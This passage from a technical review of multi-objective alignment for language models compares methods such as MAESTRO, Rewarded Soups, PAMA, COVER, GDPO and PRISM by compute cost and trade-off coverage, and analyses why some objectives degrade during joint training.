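The adversary compares each reward with the others in the same batch when it chooses weightings, so an objective doesn't dominate merely because its reward model outputs larger numbers. It also keeps a spread of weightings instead of training only on the worst one, which could change abruptly from round to round.

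Training to maximize the average result can neglect a small group of difficult weightings. Suppose 10 percent of weightings are difficult. A policy that gains one point on the other 90 percent and loses one point on the difficult ones raises the average by 0.8 points, but its worst result drops by one point. MAESTRO's adversary would soon give such a policy more of the difficult weightings.

The researchers tested MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B. On HH-RLHF, it matched or beat all three fixed distributions for both pairs of objectives. This is the most direct evidence for the adversary, because only the choice of weightings differed. They also compared it with four other methods by the average reward at whichever weighting each method served worst:

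| Objectives | MAESTRO | Best of the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Humor and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness (Reddit posts) | −0.28 | −0.18 |

In summarization, MAESTRO did not improve results for the worst-served weighting, and three of the other methods did better. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the reward models for the two objectives scoring summaries almost independently, so the model had little trade-off to learn.

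The weighting with the lowest score isn't always the one where the model can improve most. Some weightings may have low scores even under the best possible policy, and extra training on them would be wasted. Trade-off coverage depends on the gap between the model's score and the best possible score for each weighting, but the adversary doesn't measure this gap. On the assistant tasks, MAESTRO matched or exceeded policies trained separately for each weighting, so the gap was probably small. But this comparison requires a separate training run for every weighting tested.

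The experiments use at most three objectives, and the researchers evaluated only 13 weightings of those three. The method might need changes to handle many more objectives. Eight answers per round would give a very rough picture of performance across ten objectives. The Dirichlet distribution also has only one parameter per objective, which limits the patterns it can represent. Suppose the model struggles with weightings that combine honesty with brevity or humor with safety. The distribution can't favor both groups without also favoring honesty with humor, so some of the training would go to weightings the model already handles well.

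## How compute and model size grow with the number of objectives

Covering more weightings takes more compute as well as more data. Developers can train a separate model for each weighting, train one for each objective and combine them, or train a single model that takes the weighting as part of its prompt. With ten objectives, training a model for each weighting can require more than 90,000 training runs, while training one for each objective requires ten. Model size is a separate limit, because a network that is too small can't represent a good policy however long it trains.

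### A model for each weighting

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) maximizes a weighted sum of rewards for one fixed set of preference weights. If the developer already knows the weights, one training run is enough for any number of objectives, although reward models have to score every response on all of them. The finished model takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. Covering different trade-offs takes far more compute and storage, because each additional set of weights needs another training run and another stored model.

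With weights in steps of 10 percent, each weighting shares out ten equal portions among N objectives, so the number of weightings is

(N + 9)! / (10! · (N − 1)!)

Lee and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO, trained 7-billion-parameter models this way for all 11 weightings of two objectives. The training took 101.94 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor, in this case an A100), or about 9.3 hours per model. If runs with more objectives took equally long, the totals would be:

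| Objectives | Weightings | GPU hours, one model per weighting | GPU hours, one model per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 102 | 19 |
| 3 | 66 | 612 | 28 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 9,280 | 46 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 856,000 | 93 |

Training one model for each of the 92,378 ways to weight ten objectives in steps of 10 percent would take a single GPU 98 years. Even that grid is coarse, because only one of its weightings gives all ten objectives some weight. Steps of 5 percent would produce about ten million weightings, of which 92,378 include every objective.

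In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that the grid has to be fine because a small change in preferences can change the best policy considerably. But one policy can be best for a wide range of weightings. Of the three replies to the student, C is best whenever brevity has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so with a negligible KL penalty three models would cover every weighting. In cases like this one, a developer needs fewer models than the grid has points, but can't tell in advance which weightings share a policy.

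A developer could instead train a few policies that spread out along the Pareto front and let users choose among them. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) does this by maximizing the hypervolume that the policies cover together. The method adds up the volume each policy covers, then corrects for the overlap within every possible group of policies. The default of five policies forms 31 groups, but 20 policies form about a million and 40 form about a trillion. The compute needed for this step grows linearly with the number of objectives but exponentially with the number of policies. Estimating the volume from random samples would avoid exponential growth with the number of policies, but the number of samples needed for a given accuracy would grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

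Memory is less of a problem, because the policies share most of one network and differ only in the final layer that scores the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an internal width of 4,096, each additional policy adds about 205 million parameters, or 3 percent of a 7B model.

### A model for each objective

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, needs only one training run per objective. Every run starts from the same model and maximizes a single reward. For a given preference vector, the developer then averages the resulting models parameter by parameter:

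θ(w) = w₁ · θ₁ + … + w_N · θ_N

Here θᵢ is the list of parameters of the model trained on objective i. If a parameter is 0.2 in the honesty model and 0.6 in the brevity model, weights of 75 and 25 percent give 0.3. The merged model uses no more compute per response than an ordinary one, but the developer has to store all N models and merge them again for each new weighting.

Averaging the parameters of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a network that doesn't work. It works here because the models share a pretrained starting point and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with completeness and factuality as the objectives. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for the merged models and 0.340 for MORLHF, and on Reddit posts it was 1.176 against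 1.186. Merging, which took two training runs, therefore did about as well as MORLHF, which took a whole series of them.

The evidence for more objectives is weaker. Rame and colleagues also merged four models for a helpful assistant and five for image captions. But the four reward models for the assistant all scored whether an answer was adequate, and the five caption scores all measured similarity to captions written by people. Neither test shows that merging works for objectives as different as honesty, humor and brevity.

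The method relies on the hypothesis that a merged model scores at least as well on each objective as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. Under this hypothesis, the minimum gain on each objective shrinks as more objectives are added. Suppose each model raises the score on its own objective by one point and leaves the other scores unchanged. With equal weights, the merged model would gain at least 0.5 points on each of two objectives, but the minimum falls to 0.1 points on each of ten.

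Bone Soups trains each separate model on an uneven mix of rewards, such as 70 percent of one and 30 percent of the other. A formula then converts the user's weights into merging proportions that account for these mixes. The merged model can reach results that averaging single-objective models would miss, although Lee and colleagues found that performance depends on how uneven the mixes are.

Multi-objective decoding also trains one model per objective, but combines their predictions instead of their parameters. It relies on the fact that, under a KL penalty, the best policy for one objective, πᵢ, is proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives, apart from a constant,

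π₁^w₁ · … · π_N^w_N = π₀ · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + w_N·r_N) / β )

The right-hand side is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum, so no further training is necessary. In the example with three replies, with β at 0.1 and C at (0.6, 0.6), a model trained for brevity alone picks A 98 percent of the time and C only 1.8 percent. A model trained for completeness alone picks B 98 percent of the time and C 1.8 percent. Multiplying the two together at equal weights gives a policy that picks C 58 percent of the time, the same as a model trained directly on the equal weighting. C gains because both models give it some probability, while each gives the other's usual reply almost none.

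The equation is exact for complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, and combining the predictions token by token only approximates it. All N models also have to process every token, so with ten objectives, each response takes ten times the computation of a single model. Ten complete 7B models occupy about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

### A single model for every weighting

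A model that takes the weights as part of its input needs only one training run. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, so it has to convert the user's weights into targets. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, an objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives, gets the highest available score as its target. Below that weight, the target falls linearly to the lowest score at a weight of zero. With two objectives weighted 80 and 20 percent, the first target is the maximum and the second is 40 percent of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

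At equal weights, this rule sets the target for every objective to the highest score. With two objectives, the training data may well include a response that comes close. With ten objectives, it probably doesn't, so the model has to extrapolate from responses that do well on only some of them. Adding objectives therefore increases the demands on the data, even though the method still needs only one training run.

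Panacea builds the user's preference weights into the network. It uses a version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique for fine-tuning large models that adds a pair of small matrices to each layer and trains only those. In this version, separate numbers control how strongly each part of the addition acts, and Panacea sets some of those numbers to the user's weights. The model therefore needs a few extra parameters for each objective.

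Prompt-conditioned policies such as MAESTRO take the objective weights as words in the prompt and need no change to the network. However, the prompt gets longer with each objective. At roughly 20 tokens per description, 100 objectives add 2,000 tokens to every request, which can be more than the question and answer combined.

A single run could also need to be longer to train a model on more objectives. A model with ten objectives has to train on many more combinations of objective weights than a model with two, so it gets fewer examples of each if the run stays the same length. Lee and colleagues used at most three objectives, so their results don't establish how training time would grow.

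### Measured training costs

Lee and colleagues measured the training cost of most of these methods on the same task, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives.

| Method | Training runs | Cost of each response | GPU hours for two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One per weighting | One model | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | One merged model | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | One per objective | One merged model | At least 18.78 |
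| Multi-objective decoding | One per objective | All N models for every token | Not measured |
| Rewards-in-Context | One | One model, longer prompt | 20.12 |
| Panacea | One | One model, extra parameters | 20.37 |

Training a single model isn't always faster than training one per objective. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea took slightly longer than the two runs of Rewarded Soups because they use additional stages or pass over the data more often. MAESTRO took 8.95 hours, about as long as one ordinary run. If Rewards-in-Context still took about 20 hours as objectives were added, it would become faster than Rewarded Soups at three objectives and take about a fifth as long at ten.

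MetaAligner's corrector also needs one training run, and Yang and colleagues compared the compute it uses with that of other methods. The compute figures are from 2024 and are totals across all their datasets. The win rates are averages over the objectives in each dataset after each method had improved the 7B version of LLaMA2-Chat.

| Method | GPU hours | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
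|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 1,892.3 | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 405.9 | 69.0% | 34.1% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 247.3 | 72.7% | 31.5% |
| MetaAligner, 7B corrector | 242.7 | 80.8% | 49.8% |

MORLHF took nearly eight times as long as the 7B corrector and had lower win rates. Its scores come from equal weights, so the 1,892 hours probably don't include a grid of weightings. The gap would then mostly reflect the time spent generating and scoring new responses during reinforcement learning, and a grid would multiply the MORLHF figure. The hours aren't directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who used different data and training settings.

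One corrector can also serve ten models, while training all ten with Rewards-in-Context would take about 2,500 hours. But the corrector adds computation to each response. A 7B corrector roughly doubles the computation when correcting a 7B model's output and adds about a tenth when correcting a 70B model's.

### Balancing the objectives during training

Some methods use gradients to adjust the objectives' weights at each training step so that no objective falls behind. An objective's gradient has one number for each model parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the objective. Software calculates the gradient in a backward pass, which works back through the network from the output.

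With fixed weights, the software can add up the rewards first, so one backward pass is enough for any number of objectives. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) needs the gradients g₁ to g_N separately, because it looks for the weights that make their combination as short as possible:

minimize ‖ c₁·g₁ + … + c_N·g_N ‖², with weights that are zero or more and sum to one

If the shortest combination has length zero, the model has reached a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective at once. Otherwise, a small step in the combined direction improves them all.

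He and Maghsudi consider this infeasible for large language models. The algorithm has to compare each pair of gradients, which they estimate takes about 10¹² operations for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. This is small compared with the compute used for training, which takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model of this size therefore uses 10¹² operations to train on about 17 tokens.

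The backward passes and the memory are bigger burdens. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so one forward pass and ten backward passes take about seven times the computation of an ordinary update. Ten gradients for a 7B model fill about 140 gigabytes. The burden is much smaller if the developer trains only small added matrices, as He and Maghsudi did in their 7B experiment, because each gradient then has far fewer than seven billion numbers.

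Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment (PAMA) avoids a separate backward pass for each objective. Each objective's gradient is the product of two factors. One is the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored on that objective than expected. The other describes how the parameters affect the probability of the response, and it is the same for every objective. PAMA therefore ignores the shared factor when it chooses how to weight the objectives. For this it needs only the N advantages, which a forward pass provides. It then makes a single backward pass.

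PAMA's calculation is simple enough to do by hand. It replaces negative advantages with zero, then gives all the weight to the objective with the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 0.5 and 0.2 counts as 0.2. A response that does worse than expected on either objective counts as zero and doesn't change the policy.

This could become a problem with many objectives. If training applies the rule to each response separately, as the formula suggests, only responses that beat expectations on every objective contribute. For ten independent objectives, that might be one response in 1,024. The compute PAMA uses per step would then grow slowly, but the number of steps it needs would grow exponentially. He and Maghsudi trained on only two objectives at a time, so their experiments don't test this.

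PAMA's results on two objectives are mixed. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it beat MORLHF on both positive sentiment and length. On the 7B model, where the objectives were harmlessness and long responses, it did better than MORLHF on harmlessness (0.44 against −0.13) but worse on length (3.14 against 5.35). In theory, PAMA's training is guaranteed to reach a Pareto stationary point, but the user can't choose which one, so PAMA doesn't provide trade-off coverage.

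### When the model is too small

Unlimited training can't make a network compute something its parameters can't represent. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this limit in a network simple enough to analyze exactly. A shared layer reduces each input to q numbers, and the output for each of the N tasks is a sum of those numbers with its own weights.

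Suppose the best predictions for the tasks are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the shared layer's width q is at least the number of tasks N, the layer can represent all of them, so every task can reach its best result at once and the weights on the tasks make no difference. If q is smaller than N, the layer can't represent them all, and improving one task can mean doing worse on another. With one shared number and three tasks, for example, all three predictions must be multiples of the same quantity, so the network can't match three independent targets.

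Hu and colleagues tested that case with robot-arm data, where each of three tasks was to predict the turning force on a different arm. They tried 100,000 random weightings. The results clustered where the network predicted one or two arms well, leaving a large gap in the middle of the Pareto front. MGDA and a variant of it found balanced solutions in that gap. The obstacles were the narrow layer and the use of weighted sums, but a developer who saw only the weighted results might conclude that the tasks needed more training or a finer grid of weightings.

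Their proofs show that, for this simple network, sweeping the weights generally doesn't cover the whole front. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) had noted that it does for convex problems and asked whether the same is true for neural networks. With one shared number, weighted sums reach the whole front only if no two tasks have negatively correlated best predictions, or if the developer can make this true by reversing the signs of some tasks. If the signs of the correlations were random and independent, the chance of meeting this condition would be one in two for three tasks and about one in 69 billion for ten.

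Hu and colleagues suggest choosing at random between two networks. This fills the gaps in the front on average but, like the coin toss between two replies, doesn't balance the objectives within any individual output.

Hu and colleagues analyze only linear networks, and only the cases where q is 1 or N − 1, so their result doesn't show that a language model needs one unit of width for each objective. If the rule did carry over, a layer 4,096 units wide would have room for 4,096 objectives, and width would hardly matter in practice. The theory fits a reward model better than a policy, because a reward model can have a separate output for each objective, while a policy produces a single response that is judged on all of them. A wide enough network can predict 1 for one task and 0 for another from the same input, but extra width can't make one response meet contradictory demands.

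### What multilingual models suggest about size

Researchers have measured the effect of model size more thoroughly for languages than for preferences. Adding languages to a model without enlarging it can lower its performance on each language, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) credits this idea to Alexis Conneau and colleagues and estimates how much larger a model must be to avoid this loss. The study covers 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages.

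They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. For a model with P parameters that trains on K languages, with D tokens in each, they fitted the formula

loss = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / P^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The next term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponent 0.11 means that the size term grows as languages are added to a model of fixed size. Four times as many languages raise it by 16 percent, and 100 times as many raise it by 66 percent. The exponent −0.04 means that adding languages lowers the data term, because languages help one another slightly and each needs less data of its own.

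Longpre and colleagues then calculated how to add languages without increasing the loss on any of them, using as little extra compute as possible. The first row of this table comes from their paper, and the others extend their formula.

| Number of languages | Parameters | Total data | Data per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | × 0.69 | × 3.8 |
| × 10 | × 1.7 | × 5.3 | × 0.53 | × 9.3 |
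| × 100 | × 3.1 | × 28 | × 0.28 | × 87 |

Training compute grows almost in proportion to the number of languages. One model for 100 languages takes about 87 times the training compute of a single-language model, only a little less than training 100 separate models. The savings in storage are much greater, because the joint model is about three times the size of a single-language model, while 100 separate models would take up a hundred times the space. Generating each response with the joint model also takes about three times as much compute.

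In the formula, more parameters and data can always compensate for added languages, so there is no maximum number. This fits the view that only data and compute set the limit. But the formula is a curve fitted to existing models, so it can't establish what would happen far beyond them. Longpre and colleagues also assume that the developer samples every language equally, and they don't model the effect of repeating scarce text.

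The averages don't show differences between languages. In a separate test of language pairs, related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language tested. Often only one language in a pair benefited. The compute and model size needed to add a preference objective could likewise depend on which objectives the model has already learned.

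The multilingual figures could overstate how much a model has to grow to satisfy more preference objectives. A model has to learn the vocabulary and grammar of each new language during pretraining, whereas a new objective often concerns a quality already described in its pretraining data, and so may need far fewer additional parameters.

They could also understate the difficulty, because a model can answer one user in French and the next in Hindi. The evidence is therefore about how many languages a model can handle separately, rather than how many objectives it can satisfy in the same response. Some objectives also contradict each other by definition, unlike losses in two languages.

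MetaAligner's larger correctors did better on unseen objectives, which is the closest evidence for preferences. But three model sizes and ten objectives are too few to fit a formula like the one for languages.

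## Why some objectives get worse during joint training

A larger model and a longer training run don't guarantee that every objective improves. Often some keep improving while another rises and then falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this interference. They count it when an objective's score falls below its earlier peak and at least one other objective improves after that peak. The fall must exceed both the usual variation between measurements and 15 percent of the range that the score covered during training.

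Objectives that contradict each other by definition will behave this way, but so can objectives that a single response could satisfy together.

### The covariance law

Two scores have positive covariance if responses that are above average on one tend to be above average on the other. Lu and Jiang prove that a small training step improves an objective if its reward has positive covariance with the combined score across the responses the model currently writes, and worsens it if that covariance is negative.

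The proof starts from one training step with a KL penalty, using the current policy as the reference. As before, the best new policy multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential factor and rescales the results. Here the factor is exp(η · s), where s is the combined score and η is the step size. For a small η, exp(η · s) is about 1 + η · s, and the rescaling subtracts the average score s̄:

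new π(y|x) ≈ π(y|x) · (1 + η · (s(x, y) − s̄))

Multiplying both sides by the objective's reward rᵢ and adding up over all responses gives

change in average rᵢ ≈ η · Cov(rᵢ, s)

with the covariance averaged over prompts. The error is proportional to η², so the law is reliable only for small steps.

Lu and Jiang illustrate it with a model that writes only two responses to a prompt. The student's email can supply the numbers. Replies A and B again score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on brevity and completeness. If brevity has 60 percent of the weight, the combined scores are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Let p be the probability of A. Each step adds η · (0.6 − 0.4) to the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)), so p climbs toward 1 and average completeness falls toward zero. The covariance between completeness and the combined score is

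p · (1 − p) · (1 − 0) · (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.2 · p · (1 − p)

which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Starting from p = 0.5 with η = 1, the law predicts that completeness will fall by 0.05 in the first step, and the exact calculation agrees to within 0.001. Completeness is down to 0.12 after ten steps and 0.02 after twenty.

An objective can get worse even when a good compromise exists, if the model rarely writes that compromise. Suppose the model also writes reply C, which scores 0.6 on both objectives, but only once for every 50 times it writes A. A and C have the same combined score, so training removes B without changing the ratio of A to C. Average completeness ends near 0.01, although a policy that always wrote C would have the same combined score and an average completeness of 0.6.

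### How the number of objectives matters

When the combined score is a weighted sum, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(rᵢ, s) = wᵢ · Var(rᵢ) + the sum of wⱼ · Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the other objectives

The first part is the objective's contribution to its own improvement, and it can't be negative. It shrinks as more objectives share the weight. Suppose there are N objectives with equal weights and a variance of 1, and one hard objective has a correlation of −0.2 with each of the others. Its covariance with the combined score is then

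(1 − 0.2 · (N − 1)) / N

| Objectives (N) | Covariance of the hard objective with the combined score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.08 |
| 20 | −0.14 |

With three objectives, a small step improves the hard one. With six, the step has no effect on the hard objective to first order, and with ten it makes that objective worse, even though the conflict with each of the others is mild. When the correlation is weaker, it takes more objectives to reach the point of zero effect: 11 at a correlation of −0.1 and 101 at −0.01.

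These figures don't depend on whether the other objectives are distinct. Nine near-duplicates of brevity would lower completeness as much as nine unrelated objectives with the same correlations. A developer who lists an easy objective under several names therefore makes the hard one more likely to fall.

Changing the weights can reverse the result. In this example, the hard objective improves whenever it has more than a sixth of the total weight, whatever the value of N. With ten objectives, its share would have to rise from 10 percent to about 17 percent. But at most five objectives can each have more than a sixth, so changing the weights couldn't keep every objective in a long list from getting worse if they all conflicted this strongly.

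The law also implies that the objectives can't all fall at once. The weighted sum of their covariances with the combined score equals the variance of that score, so at least one objective improves as long as the variance is above zero.

### Nine ways of combining objectives

Lu and Jiang tested whether a better way of combining objectives would avoid interference. Their main experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards from earlier work by Lu and colleagues. Accuracy requires the right final answer. Clarity requires a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". Brevity requires a response shorter than the average of all the model's responses so far in training. This average falls as the responses get shorter, so the brevity reward keeps favoring even shorter ones.

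Five of the nine algorithms combine the rewards:

- linear weighting, with equal weights
- dynamic weighting, the method of Lu and colleagues, which shifts weight toward objectives with more room to improve
- a Lagrangian method, which sets minimum scores for some objectives and raises their weights when they fall short
- smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its target
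- PAMA, which needs only one backward pass for all objectives

The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, combine or balance the objectives using their separate gradients or losses.

On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, eight of the nine algorithms improved brevity and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak by 0.10 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drop was under MGDA. The ninth algorithm, PAMA, failed to learn the task. On the instruction-tuned version, accuracy began at 0.48, peaked between 0.53 and 0.58, and ended below its starting value under every algorithm except PAMA.

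On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, only linear weighting caused interference, and accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak. PAMA again failed to learn, and the other seven algorithms improved all three objectives.

Larger models followed the same pattern:

| Model | Earlier accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 (peak) | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.74 (start) | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 (start) | 0.38 |
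| DeepSeek-7B | 0.23 (start) | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.31 (start) | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, algebra problems | 0.49 (start) | 0.95 |

The first four models shortened their responses to about 100 tokens, while Qwen3-8B shortened its own only from about 1,900 tokens to 650. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the algorithm, and going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters within the Qwen2.5 family didn't prevent the fall.

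### Joint training as the cause

Accuracy might have fallen simply because reinforcement learning is unstable. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on each objective alone. Accuracy is the average of three runs, and the fall is measured from each run's peak.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall in accuracy | Final clarity | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
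| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Brevity only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Joint training more than doubled the fall from peak accuracy, compared with the accuracy-only run. The test set has only about 100 problems, so chance inflates the highest of many measurements, but this affects both runs.

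Training for accuracy alone also raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89, so those two objectives seem to support each other. The loss more likely comes from the pressure to be brief, since joint training cut responses to less than a quarter of their length under accuracy-only training.

When the objectives were weighted equally, accuracy fell with more training, from an average of 0.465 between steps 20 and 40 to 0.359 by step 315. Most of the compute in that run went into training that lowered accuracy. Stopping early would have preserved accuracy but given up later improvements in the other objectives.

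Accuracy can fall even when training succeeds at its stated task. With equal weights, brevity counts as much as accuracy, so a policy can give up accuracy and still raise the combined score. That could be the correct result at this weighting if the goal is trade-off coverage, but it is a failure if the goal is joint satisfaction, because a short, clear response with a wrong answer doesn't meet the accuracy standard.

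### What the covariance law leaves unexplained

A common test for conflict between objectives compares their gradients. If two gradients point in opposing directions, a step that improves one objective harms the other. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients in three models were mostly neutral or slightly aligned, and moved closer to neutral as training went on. A developer relying on this test would have expected no interference.

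The covariance law did only slightly better. Further experiments covered instruction following (IFEval), short Python programs (MBPP) and news summaries (XSum). The table compares each objective's fall under equal weights with the share of training prompts on which that objective had a negative covariance with the combined score.

| Objective | Earlier score | Final score | Prompts with negative covariance |
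|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (IFEval) | Starting value | 0.04 lower | 42% |
| Accuracy (MATH-500) | 0.50 | 0.36 | Almost none |
| Programs that pass their tests (MBPP) | 0.565 | 0.424 | Almost none |
| Coverage of the reference summary (XSum) | 0.241 | 0.054 | 1.9% |

Negative covariance was common only for the smallest of the four falls. In the other three, the average covariance was positive, so the law predicted improvement. Lu and Jiang explain that the law describes a single step and can't predict where a long run will end. The derivation also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on one prompt can therefore change the answers to others in ways the covariance doesn't measure.

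The worked case with ten objectives is therefore a sound argument that adding objectives can cause interference. But the experiments don't show that negative covariance is the usual cause, and a developer can't rule out interference by checking that every covariance is positive.

### Why Qwen3-1.7B mostly escaped

To explain the difference between models, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the slope of the combined score to stay steep wherever the score is far from its maximum:

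½ · (length of the gradient)² ≥ μ · (best possible score − current score)

If μ is positive, training can't stall far below the best combined score. A proof shows that this holds under certain assumptions and that μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability. The formula uses the odds of that response, which are about 0.01 at a probability of 1 percent and 1 at a probability of 50 percent. μ also depends on whether the gradients from different tokens in a response reinforce or cancel each other. On this account, Qwen3 may start closer to responses that are accurate, brief and clear, while Qwen2.5 gets stuck on ones that satisfy only the easier objectives.

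This explanation is untested. The researchers think the token-level quantities would take too much compute to calculate for modern models, and an approximate training method based on the idea didn't bring the gains they had hoped for. A positive μ also guarantees improvement only in the combined score, which can rise while the score on one objective falls.

The Qwen3 results are consistent with the view that data and compute set the limit and that better pretraining prevents interference. But the two model families differ in many ways, so the comparison can't establish which difference mattered.

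### Raising the weight of a struggling objective

Lu and Jiang also built a controller, COVER, to reduce interference. After each update, it estimates how strongly each objective's reward covaries with the weight the update gave each response. It smooths these estimates over time and raises an objective's weight if its smoothed estimate is below a chosen target. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

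These results are for accuracy on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model:

| Target | Final weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final brevity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The highest target reduced the fall by about a third, though brevity got somewhat worse. But the smoothed covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the targets of 0.20 and above, so COVER gradually shifted weight to accuracy at every step of training. A target of 0.15, which the covariance could reach, brought no improvement.

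COVER also reduced the fall on the programming task from 0.141 to 0.090, but summary coverage still collapsed, losing nearly half its value within ten steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, while with a target of 0.40, accuracy fell by 0.49 from its peak within 210 steps. A developer would therefore have to find the right target for each model. When there are many objectives, COVER can give only a few of them a large share of the weight.

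### Normalizing each reward separately

Some of the loss may come from how training methods process the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, has the model write several responses to each prompt. To calculate a response's advantage, it adds up the response's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Lu and Jiang found interference under GRPO too, in 21 of 30 runs on three models.

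Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this calculation discards information. Suppose two responses are scored on ten pass-or-fail rewards. If one response passes a single objective and the other passes none, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. If the first response passes all ten, the advantages are the same. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them up, so passing all ten gives an advantage of 7.1, compared with 0.71 for passing one. It then normalizes again across the whole batch, which stops the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards.

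Liu and colleagues trained models on a math task that rewarded accuracy and staying within a length limit. The accuracy reward began to decline after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. On AIME, a competition exam, accuracy was higher with GDPO than with GRPO, by up to 6.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and up to 2.3 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The study tested only two or three rewards at a time.

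Normalizing each reward separately corrects for differences in scale but not for conflicts between objectives. The worked case assumed that every reward had the same variance, and the hard objective still got worse with ten objectives. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

One recommended fix for this problem is to give the easy reward only when the hard objective reaches a threshold. Suppose half of a model's responses are short, and 30 percent of the short ones and 70 percent of the long ones are correct. A reward for brevity then has a covariance of −0.10 with accuracy. If only correct responses can earn that reward, the covariance becomes +0.075. A pass-or-fail reward that only correct responses can earn never has a negative covariance with accuracy.

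A long chain of such conditions would be hard to train on because very few responses would meet all the earlier conditions and earn the last reward.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

A developer can also keep the objectives apart during training and combine them when the model writes. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PRISM, which trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy for responses that fail on any of them. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. PRISM chooses each token by taking a weighted sum of the positive policies' scores for every possible next token and subtracting a fraction of the negative policy's scores.

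PRISM is similar to multi-objective decoding, but it needs only one network and uses the mixed policy to generate its training responses. Users can also change the weights without retraining.

Liang and colleagues measured how often an answer to a science question satisfied two objectives jointly, by being both correct and in the required format.

| Model and test | PRISM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
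| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, ScienceQA | 68.5% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA | 28.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ScienceQA | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA | 28.6% | 27.5% |

The large gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, came mostly from formatting. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B used the right format in 81 percent of its answers with PRISM and at most 28 percent with the other methods. Its accuracy was 33.0 percent with PRISM and 30.8 percent with the best other method. The larger model gained very little.

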